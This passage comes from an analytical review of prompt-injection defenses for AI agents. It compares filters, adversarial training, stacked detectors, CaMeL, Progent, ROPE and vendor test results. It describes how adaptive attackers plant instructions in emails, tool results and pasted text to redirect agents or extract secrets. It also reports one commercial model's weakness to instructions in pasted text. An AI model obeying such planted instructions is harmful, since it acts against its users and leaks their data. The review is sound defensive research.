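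The program counts each distinct combination of harmful result, attack method and place where the text was planted as one vulnerability if at least one test succeeded. These three parts roughly correspond to an attack's exit route, technique and entry channel. An undefended agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model, had 96 vulnerabilities. It had 89 with Spotlighting (7.3% fewer), 84 with PIGuard (12.5% fewer) and 78 with MELON (18.8% fewer). All six attack methods that worked on the undefended agent still worked against each defense.

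That last result is weaker evidence against the defenses than it sounds. With only six categories, the count is coarse. A method also stays on the list if it succeeds even once, so a defense that made a method fail 99 times in 100 would not shorten the list. The vulnerability counts are finer, but they come from one target model, and a difference of a few could easily be due to chance.

Still, the vulnerability counts are useful because they rank the defenses differently than success rates do. PIGuard lowered the share of successful tests in AgentDojo's simulated settings the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON lowered it only to 51.0% but removed the most vulnerabilities. A developer who wants this particular attacker to succeed less often would choose PIGuard, and one who wants fewer separate problems to fix might choose MELON. Both leave an agent with many vulnerabilities, which matters if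 attackers can choose the easiest one to exploit.

He and colleagues also tried three other automated attackers, all adaptive, on the same undefended model, and these succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. Two of them had done well against older models. They revise the wording of an attack but keep the user's task fixed, and newer models seem to have become good at resisting that. So an adaptive test can also give false assurance if the attacker adapts in only one respect.

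ASPIRE's rates are higher partly because it writes the user's request as well as the planted text, which no outsider can do. The request is harmless, but ASPIRE chooses it to lead the agent to the planted text. An attacker who plants text on a supplier's web page has to wait for somebody in the office to ask about that supplier.

### What real attackers lack

Supporters of partial fixes can reply that the attackers in these studies, like the one Damianakis and Psounis built, had more attempts, feedback and knowledge than a real outside attacker usually has. Nasr and colleagues state that they set out to learn whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break.

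Some of these advantages matter less than they seem to. The search program was allowed 800 queries, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro it typically needed between 13 and 46 when it succeeded. An attacker can also buy a copy of a widely sold product, practice on it unnoticed, and send the victim only the finished text. The search did well even without knowledge of the defense. On an open model from Meta, it beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without details of how MELON worked and in 95% with them. Practicing is harder against a company that has built its own agent and kept the design secret, so these advantages matter more there.

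Results from newer models and complete products also give the reply some support. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. The most successful broke six scenarios (6.2%), and AgentDojo's fixed attack alone had already broken four. A gap of two scenarios is weak evidence for the measurement claim, at least for that model. Rahman and Kim (2026) found in *The Framing Gap* that rewording a request could take GPT-4o from never complying to always complying, while the ChatGPT product resisted in all 48 valid trials.

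Even an attacker with unrealistic advantages can show that readers are wrong to infer robustness from a reported 0% attack success rate on fixed attacks. The researchers showed this for PIGuard, MELON, DataFilter and Meta-SecAlign. The result does not necessarily apply to defenses they did not test, and Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not score well even on fixed attacks.

Everyday risk also depends on how many people attack, how many of them persist, and how much damage each success does, and none of these studies measured these factors. The PIGuard results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the share of persistent attackers matters. Suppose an office receives 990 copies of a well-known attack in a year and also has ten attackers who keep revising until they succeed or give up. At the measured rates, about 307 of these 1,000 would succeed without PIGuard and about seven with it, a reduction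 of 98%. If all 1,000 were persistent attackers, PIGuard would reduce the number of successes from 1,000 to 710, or by 29%.

Both calculations use the same test results and differ only in what they assume about who is attacking. Even in the favorable case, persistent attackers account for all seven remaining successes, and they are probably the ones who chose this office for a reason.

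## Experiments on training models against a few kinds of attack

Filters and prompt wording don't change the model itself. Developers can also retrain the model to ignore planted text, usually by adversarial training, which has three steps.

The developer first collects attacks that work. A program writes texts to plant in simulated tasks, such as paying a bill or sorting mail, and keeps every text that gets the agent to do what the attacker wants. The program is often a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which each success earns a reward that makes similar texts more likely.

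Next, the developer retrains the agent on the collected attacks. Teaching it to refuse is not enough, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent needs the genuine information around the planted text. One method, fine-tuning on examples, trains the agent to copy the actions it took on the same task without an attack. The other is reinforcement learning again, where the agent chooses its own actions and gets a reward only when it finishes the user's task and ignores the attacker's instructions.

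Finally, the developer tests the agent on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Suppose the office assistant was trained on thousands of fake IT notices. It may have learned to ignore planted instructions in general, or only those in fake IT notices, and testing it on more of these notices won't show which.

### More attacks, weaker defense

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program that finds more working attacks also produces a better-trained agent. They ran two attacking programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 simulated tasks. They then retrained two small open models on each program's successful attacks, using each of the two methods. They tested the retrained models in 40 AgentDojo scenarios against one fixed attack and two adaptive ones, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives the worst case, which is the highest success rate among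 the three attacks.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer: attacks found | RL-Hammer: worst case after training | PISmith: attacks found | PISmith: worst case after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 27.5% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 4,282 | 15.0% | 7,132 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 25.0% | 1,783 | 27.5% |
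| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 1,671 | 15.0% | 1,783 | 20.0% |

Training on the larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups. But there are only 40 scenarios, so each is 2.5 percentage points, and the two collections differ by only one or two scenarios in each of the last three rows. The gap is sizable only in the first row, at 19 scenarios against 11. Part of that gap may have another cause, since the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks (53 of 97, compared with 59). The results are good evidence that the 2,850 extra attacks brought no reliable improvement, but weak evidence that they weakened the defense.

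The rates are also a poor guide to everyday risk. He and colleagues chose scenarios in which a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B, to save computing time, and they describe the result as a stress test. Both models are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

Fine-tuning looks safer than reinforcement learning in the table, but the fine-tuned agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Llama's completion rate fell from 40% before training to about 16% after fine-tuning on either collection. He et al. suggest that fine-tuning can make an agent more likely to give up when harmless text is phrased as a command.

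### Why rewordings teach little

Two prompt injections can share almost no words and still use the same technique, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. Once an agent has learned to ignore that pretense, training on more versions of it teaches the agent little. A collection of 7,000 attacks may therefore teach an agent to resist only a few techniques.

Attacking programs tend to produce such collections because they are rewarded for each success, and repeating a technique that works is the easiest way to get more reward. RL-Hammer and PISmith also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the program could earn this reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

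Damianakis and Psounis found a similar trade-off when they ran their attacking program in two ways, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The program broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue when it kept refining one strong starting text, compared with 42.9% using 31 techniques when it worked through the whole catalogue. They did not train a model on either set of attacks, so their experiment doesn't show which set would be better to train on.

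To check whether a lack of variety explained their results, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack had redirected the agent. They condensed these descriptions into a list of basic techniques, and a second model graded from 0 to 1 how fully the list explained attacks from an unseen family. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 even as its collection of attacks kept growing, and PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. The team's own program, which rewards unfamiliar techniques, reached about 0.60.

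The scores fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the grader that produced them against human judgment, and He and colleagues do not claim that low variety was the only cause. Damianakis and Psounis cite a cleaner comparison from jailbreak research, in which models trained on the same amount of data resisted unseen attacks better when the training attacks covered more skills.

### Two cases in which another vector got worse

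The evidence so far suggests that narrow training doesn't change a model's vulnerability to other vectors. Critics would have a much stronger case if it increased that vulnerability. Two reported cases come close to showing such an increase, one involving attack techniques and the other entry channels.

He and colleagues reported the first experiment in June 2026, in the paper that compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses. They trained Qwen3-4B on a set of fixed attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer, and the new attacks clustered on two of AgentDojo's templates. After training, attacks from the InjecAgent family, which were not in its training set, succeeded in 30.7% of cases, up from 25.7%, or about 21 more successes in 420 cases.

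Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to adding the clustered attacks to adversarial training. However, the 25.7% appears to be the rate for the model with no adversarial training, since *PIPETTE* gives the same figure for the undefended Qwen3-4B. If so, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the clustered attacks from that of the fixed ones.

The same training lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. He and colleagues label these attacks unseen, but 33.3% is also the undefended model's average across five attack families in *PIPETTE*, and those five include the two templates on which the training attacks clustered. If training had stopped those two completely and changed nothing else, the average would have fallen to 19.4%. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from attacks the model had practiced on, so the drop doesn't establish that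 the training carried over to others.

An adaptive search gives better evidence that the protection carried over. It succeeded on 23 of 40 vulnerable cases (57.5%) before the retraining and 16 (40.0%) after. The retrained model therefore seems safer against an attacker who searches for a weakness, but less safe against InjecAgent attacks. He and colleagues say the model had learned brittle filters tied to the two templates. That would explain why InjecAgent's success rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. With only one small model tested, the rise could also be an accident of that training run.

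The other case is Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model that Anthropic released in September 2026. Damianakis and Psounis, citing the company's system card, write that training the model to recognize injections in tool results also made early snapshots (versions saved during development) more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. One plausible reason is that pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, and a model trained to recognize injections in tool results may treat everything in that message as the user's instructions.

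Anthropic does not seem to have fully corrected this before release. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weakness as text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists obeying instructions in pasted text among the problems developers may notice, and recommends marking such text. Developers therefore have to use one narrow mitigation, prompt wording, to limit a side effect of another.

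This is probably the clearest example of the measurement claim in a released product. The model matched or beat its predecessor on all the reported tests but got worse in a way those tests did not detect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists among the improvements that the model is "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", without distinguishing between entry channels. An office manager who relied on that line might feel more confident about pasting a stranger's email into the chat, when more caution would be wiser.

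In its defense, Anthropic disclosed the problem and told developers what to do about it. The tradeoff may also have been a good one, because an agent that reads hundreds of web pages and emails through its tools gets far more untrusted text that way than from what its user is likely to paste.

### Training on a wider range of attacks

Adversarial training does not have to be narrow. The program that He and colleagues built to reward unfamiliar techniques found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith had. Training on them gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four setups. For Qwen3-4B, that rate was 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with fine-tuning. A large collection is therefore not a disadvantage if it is also varied. However, the three collections also differed in size and in how the programs gathered them, so variety may not fully explain the result.

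The complete PIPETTE method also rewards the agent for reasoning, before each action, about both whether the text it has just read tries to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request. The table shows how often the stronger of two adaptive searches succeeded on the 40 scenarios. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defenses that also rely on training.

| Model | No added defense | Earlier trained defense | PIPETTE | Ordinary tasks completed without PIPETTE, then with it |
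|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% | 40%, then 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% | 94%, then 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Not tested | 10.0% | 51%, then 49% |

The weaker search succeeded in 0% to 5% of scenarios with PIPETTE. These are large improvements with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks, and testing only with fixed attacks would have missed part of them. On Qwen3.6-27B, the adaptive search succeeded six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE, while fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both (0.52% for SecOPD and 0.48% for PIPETTE).

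A better-equipped attacker would probably do better against PIPETTE too. The searches used a small attacking model and about 250 attempts per scenario, with no instructions tailored to the defense. The stronger search follows the method that Nasr and colleagues used to reach a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, but here it reached only 12.5% against a version of the same defense. The test also resembled the training fairly closely. The tasks differed, but both sets used mail, calendar and banking tools, and some of the attackers' goals were similar.

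Commercial models provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis treat Claude Haiku 5.5 as an already defended target because Anthropic trains its models to resist injection. Their four adaptive attackers each broke at most 6.2% of 97 scenarios, despite making as many as 601 attempts at each scenario. One of the four had broken 84.1% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, but broke only 5.2% on Haiku. The most successful attacker on Haiku broke six scenarios, all among the 57 set in the simulated bank, Slack workspace and travel service, where its success rate was 10.5%.

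There is no version of Haiku without this training to compare it with, so the result does not show how much the training contributed or how varied it was. AgentDojo also plants its attacks in material that the agent reads through tools, never in pasted text, so a model with the same weakness as Opus 5.5 could score just as well.

Large developers have reached much the same view as He and colleagues on the variety of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company uses to find weaknesses before wider deployment and trains by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. According to Damianakis and Psounis, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of techniques when it trained against a single defender, and OpenAI now requires it to use more than one style of attack. Damianakis and Psounis also report that Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models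 on a broad variety of attacks, since models trained on hand-written ones may not resist others. Google DeepMind rewards its own attacking program for new kinds of manipulation, not for new wordings.

These companies have probably seen more attacks on their own models than anyone else, so their agreement is some evidence. Outsiders can't easily check how varied the training is, because the companies judge variety by inspection or use unpublished lists of techniques. Their experience also limits OpenAI's case for many rounds of narrow fixes, because each round adds protection only if the attacking program keeps finding different weaknesses, and a program rewarded only for success tends to stop finding them.

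### When narrow training carries over

An agent trained on a narrow set of attacks can learn a defense that applies broadly. In their June experiment, He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a reasoning step, in which it had to check each planned action against the user's request. The average success rate of the fixed attacks fell to 4.2%, from 19.6% without the reasoning step. The agent also completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, up from 49.5%.

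This time the improvement must have extended beyond the two templates used in training. If the average again covers five families, the other three had an average attack success rate of at most 7.0%, even if the two templates never succeeded, down from 32.4% on the undefended model.

The difference probably comes from what the agent learned to check. If it learned the typical features of planted text, it is safe only until an attacker writes text without them. Comparing its next action with the user's request should help against new techniques, and perhaps new entry channels, because the attacker cannot rewrite that request. The request must be specific enough to rule out the attacker's goal, however, and an open one, such as dealing with the morning's mail, rules out few actions.

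Training that teaches the features of an attack can still carry over to new wordings and new tasks, which may be enough against people who reuse known attacks. SecAlign reports that training on two simple types of attack also produced resistance to stronger ones not seen in training, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. Resistance to an unfamiliar fixed attack is weak evidence of resistance to somebody who keeps trying. The adaptive search in the June experiment succeeded in 11 of 40 cases even with the reasoning step.

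## Tests of combined defenses and of limits on what an agent can do

Few companies rely on a single filter or round of training. Supporters of partial fixes can therefore accept every result about single defenses and still expect a combination to withstand attacks. A fair test gives attackers as much knowledge and time to break the combination as they had to break each defense alone.

### Stacked detectors

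Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still got past several detectors working together, and concluded that adding detectors does not fix the underlying weakness. This shows that a determined attacker can succeed, but not how many attackers the combined detectors would stop.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025, making 461,640 submissions. Each submission was one email. To succeed, it had to reach the assistant, get past the defenses and make the assistant send a message with the right content to the right address. Participants knew how the defenses worked, learned which steps each email had completed and faced no penalty for failing, but they could not see the assistant's replies.

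The organizers tested Spotlighting and three detectors, first separately and then together. The first detector was a Microsoft text classifier. The second, TaskTracker, compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads an email to see whether it has drifted from the user's task. The third, the judge, was a language model instructed to look for injections. The table shows how many of the teams that tried the contest's data theft scenario on GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded.

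| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All four together | 16.6% |

The stack let through about half as many teams as the best single defense. That is a substantial gain against attackers who knew which defenses they faced, though one team in six still beat the stack. Teams chose which levels to attempt, so the percentages may partly reflect which teams tried each level. Abdelnabi and colleagues got a similar ranking when they counted only teams that had solved several levels.

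Counting teams is also a severe way to score a defense, because a team that succeeds once after thousands of failures still counts as a success. When the organizers later ran the judge on 25,323 emails that had made the assistant send a message, it detected 99.4% of them. That rate is a better guide to how the judge would handle mass mailings, while the 31.8% is more relevant to persistent attackers.

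In the same replay, the classifier missed 39.6% of the emails and TaskTracker missed 23.9%. Together they missed 11.0%, close to the 9.5% expected if their failures were independent, presumably because one examines the wording and the other examines the model's reaction to it. Adding more detectors to the judge lowered the share of emails missed from 0.6% to 0.2%. But nobody had written these emails to beat that particular combination, so the replay is weaker evidence about adaptive attackers than the contest is.

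Layers also seem to have helped because the attacker had to meet conflicting requirements. An email bland enough to pass a detector was usually too weak to make the assistant try to send a message. It tried to send one after about 19% of the emails that a detector caught, but only 4% of those that escaped detection.

In the contest's second phase, nobody beat the full stack of defenses on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers had updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, added defensive instructions, cleaned the incoming text and blocked rewordings of attacks from the first phase. They cannot tell which change mattered, and this phase was shorter and used only the two simplest scenarios. Still, the result supports OpenAI's case for repeated rounds of fixes. Blocking rewordings of known attacks is a very narrow mitigation, but it was part of a combination that withstood five weeks of attacks.

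In the contest, information could leave only through a message the assistant sent. Stacking defenses can also make an assistant less useful. The organizers set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, but if three detectors each flagged nearly 5% with no overlap, an office would lose almost 15% of its ordinary mail.

A test that targets only one layer can easily overrate a combined defense. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) adapted 20 attacks to evade one detector. That detector caught none of them, but the full set of defenses caught all 20. Munirathinam, who wrote the software, calls this partial support for combining detectors. An attacker who adapted to every layer might do much better, as in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which several layers failed in turn.

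### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Detectors leave the final decision with a model that has read the attacker's text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes that decision away from the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, explains how the original design works.

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to send the holiday calendar to the colleague who requested it this morning. A "privileged" model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the sender's address, and send the calendar there. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs the address, a separate "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. That model has no tools and cannot add steps to the program, so an instruction planted in the email to delete files has no effect.

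Planted text could still supply a false address. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Just before the program sends anything, a fixed policy allows or refuses the call based on the tool, the values and their labels. For example, if the calendar's label permits only staff to read it, the policy would refuse a call that sends it to a stranger.

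The entry channel matters less in this design because the check happens when the agent tries to act. An address from an email, a web page or a shared file gets an untrusted label, and persuasive wording doesn't change the label. The main exception is text that users paste into their own requests. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such schemes treat the user's input as trusted, so a stranger's text pasted there starts with the wrong label. Claude Opus 5.5 also has trouble with pasted text, but for a different reason.

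CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers did not aim to stop attacks that only make the assistant tell the user something false, and they demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak despite the labels.

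Incomplete tracking of untrusted data can remove much of the benefit. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL's two models without the labels. Adding ordinary labels lowered the rate only to 23.1%. A strict version, which also tracked how untrusted data influenced the program's decisions, lowered it to zero. The researchers add that writing complete policies is much harder in real products than in a benchmark.

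CaMeL's largest practical problem may be that it plans a task before reading the data involved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) suggests that the loss of utility will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely for tasks whose steps follow from the request, but better planning probably won't help much when the request is "do what this email asks", because even a perfect planner cannot list steps it hasn't read.

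### Progent and permission for each action

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which actions an agent may take and with what inputs, but does not track where each input came from. It places a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use, such as allowing Slack posts only to a particular colleague. The check blocks any action that no rule permits. An assistant allowed only to read mail and post that colleague a summary could not forward the inbox to a stranger, even if a planted email instructed it to.

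A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program uses logic to check whether each proposed change would expand the agent's permissions. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any expansion needs approval. In AgentDojo, only 6% of changes were expansions, so a person would not have to approve every step.

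Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and largely preserved utility. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user, so this result does not show the value of the approval step. The low rate depended partly on a language model that read untrusted text but seldom proposed harmful permissions. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

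Progent also worked well when added to models trained to resist prompt injection. It cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% on Meta-SecAlign, stopping more than nine in ten of the fixed attacks that the training had missed.

### Tests by other researchers

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They repeated the experiment three times. In their adaptive attack, they presented the harmful action as a routine, approved step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

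| AgentDojo setting | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the office setting provides no evidence of this because the attack never worked there, even without a defense. The averages for the other two settings are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

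The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think its softer wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten attack design on eight user tasks per setting, and they say the result does not establish that Progent can resist a strong attacker. With Progent, the agent completed only 27% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle.

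In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared defenses on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to change their plans as they read. They used the automated attacker from AutoDojo, which has the same first author as *ROPE*. This stronger attacker did better, with a success rate against Progent above 12% on two of the three models tested.

DRIFT, another structural defense, predicts a plan from the user's request and has a language model judge departures from it. On one large open model, the adaptive attacker raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. The increases on the other two models were smaller, from 3.2% to 7.4% and from 2.6% to 5.4%. So the measurement claim also applies to some defenses outside the agent's model. Ma and colleagues convincingly attribute the increases to DRIFT's judge having to read the attacker's text, which means the attacker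 can try to persuade the judge as well.

Their own defense, ROPE, uses ordinary software instead of a language model for the final check. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model uses the request to decide which sources may supply each sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment. The source could be the request itself, a named sender whose identity the mail system has verified, or the user's protected records. When the agent tries to act, the software checks whether the detail appears in an accepted source. An attacker cannot add a stranger's account number to an accepted source by rewording a planted email.

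On AgentDyn, the fixed attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against ROPE, and the adaptive attacker did hardly any better. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense, 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent, and none with CaMeL. ROPE's developers ran these comparisons themselves, on a benchmark that suits a defense designed, like ROPE, to let plans change.

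In an independent test, Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on an undefended agent in AgentDojo and replayed each one once, unchanged, with a defense in place. In 351 scenarios, 2.6% of the attacks succeeded again with DRIFT, 7.7% with Progent and 8.3% with ROPE. The defenses also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. An attacker who adapted to each defense would do at least as well as these replayed attacks.

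ROPE had the highest rate in this replay despite nearly perfect scores on AgentDyn, possibly because some AgentDojo attacks don't need a forbidden recipient or account. Ma and colleagues found 51 successful fixed attacks across both benchmarks, 44 of them in AgentDojo. In 23 of those 44, the agent merely recommended the attacker's hotel to the user. In the other 21, it sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to someone the user had chosen. ROPE correctly approved these recipients, but it does not check the content of messages.

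ROPE's strict check also blocks legitimate tasks. One user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused, as it would have refused a number planted by an attacker. In tests without any attack, 83 of 411 tasks failed with a refusal of this kind. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described the same problem in their travel refund example. A system with no evidence to distinguish an honest request from a false one has to treat them alike.

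### An output filter that held

Another study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), seems at first to favor one simple measure over everything else. It placed three secrets, including an access token, in the standing instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. An automated attacker then tried to get the model to reveal them, sending ten messages per round and building new ones from the five that had come closest.

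The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defense. Input screening failed in round 39, and a rule against revealing credentials failed in round 49. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest of the single defenses that depended on the model, failing in round 277. Only the two configurations with an output filter lasted all 500 rounds. The filter was ordinary application code that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000.

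The task was very narrow. The developer knew the exact text that had to stay secret, the attacker spoke directly to the model, and the secret could leak only through the model's reply. The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact text, so both would have missed a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. The zero therefore partly reflects how the researchers scored the test. It is weak evidence of how well the defense would protect an office assistant that has to share some calendar details and withhold others, or that can send details out through a web link.

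A less prominent result is more favorable to ordinary layering. The researchers removed the output filter but kept all the other defenses. In 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, and none scored above 0.10 on a scale where each complete secret was worth 0.30. No attack extracted a complete secret in recognizable form, although every defense in the combination had leaked secrets when used alone. Deep and colleagues present layering as a way to limit damage, not as a substitute for the filter. The researchers tested Gemini's own safety filters in only one configuration, with no added defense, and the filters made almost no difference. The model revealed everything by round 10 with them on and by round 9 with them off. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends.

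### Removing a condition that attacks need

Developers can also prevent some harms without inspecting any text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things an attacker needs to steal data: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The office assistant has all three, but removing any one of them would make the theft fail, however well the attacker writes.

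Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the same idea, but its third property is broader than Willison's. It covers making changes as well as communicating externally, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, so the rule also applies to an agent that deletes files or makes payments. Many useful agents need all three properties and would have to work under supervision. One is Meta's opening example, an assistant that summarizes new mail, searches old mail and sends replies.

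The rule can give false assurance if people read it too generously. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, labels every combination of two properties "Safe", but Meta's stated aim is only to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and private files but cannot act can still give its user a false summary, which the user may act on. Human approval can also fail, because people who see many requests may start approving them by habit.

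Removing a condition that an attack needs works only if the removal is complete. An assistant that cannot send mail can still leak the calendar if it can open any web link. Once the manager has closed every route for sending data out, the attacker gains nothing by rewording the planted text or delivering it through another channel. Blocking planted text only in email does not give this protection.

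The experiments support this distinction better than a simple contrast between filters and structural defenses. Two versions of CaMeL that left some data flows untracked still let through nearly a quarter of the false-data attacks, and only the strict version stopped them all. *ROPE* reports a similar effect. When cheaper models chose the rules, they sometimes loosened the defaults, and attacks succeeded up to 5.8% of the time. Prohibiting any loosening cut that rate to zero with every model, but it also lowered the agent's task completion from 20%–23% to 15%–18%.

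A limit on what an agent can do is complete only for a particular harm. Blocking every way the assistant can send data out would keep the calendar inside the office, but planted text could still get the assistant to delete it. To describe such a limit accurately, a developer has to name the harm it prevents as well as the attacks it stopped in testing. The manager can then decide whether preventing that harm is worth losing the work the assistant can no longer do.

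## Developers' measurements of their own products

An office manager choosing an assistant cannot run experiments like these and has to rely mostly on the developer's own tests. Developers publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards give separate results for different "surfaces", the company's term for the settings in which a model works, such as coding, web browsing and computer use (operating a desktop with a mouse and keyboard).

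### A zero and its limits

The best recent result comes from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The scenarios were designed rather than randomly sampled from real attacks, and even in a random sample of 129, no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

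On a broader benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack contests, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. This was the lowest rate for any model, well below the 5.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Even with this excellent score, a company whose agent handles thousands of untrusted documents could not treat the problem as solved. A model can also score well and still have an undetected weakness, as Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, did with pasted text.

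Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny added that the success rate of prompt injection attacks falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with detectors and Auto Mode, a setting in its coding tool Claude Code. This strongly supports defense in depth, at least in coding, but it does not show that every product built on Opus 5 is as well protected.

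In tests, newer models from Anthropic and Google have resisted prompt injection better than earlier ones. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, puts the success rate of a single attack attempt in computer use at 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% for the later Mythos Preview, both with extended thinking. Townsend, writing in SecurityWeek, reports that one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Neither company treats these gains as final. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not the kind of problem that developers "solve" and move on from.

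### One model on two surfaces

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is the clearest example of how results from one surface can mislead a reader. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a constrained coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. In computer use with extended thinking, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

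A manager who saw only the coding result might let Opus 4.6 operate the office's computers, greatly underestimating the risk. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but still harmful. A software company that saw only the 78.6% result might refuse to use the model for coding tasks in which no test attack had worked.

Anthropic's card has separate tests for coding and computer use, so the attacks and goals probably differed as well as the setting, although VentureBeat describes the two results as the same attack in different settings. The computer use test may also have been small. Its two percentages correspond exactly to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and if those were the counts, the safeguards stopped the attack in three scenarios.

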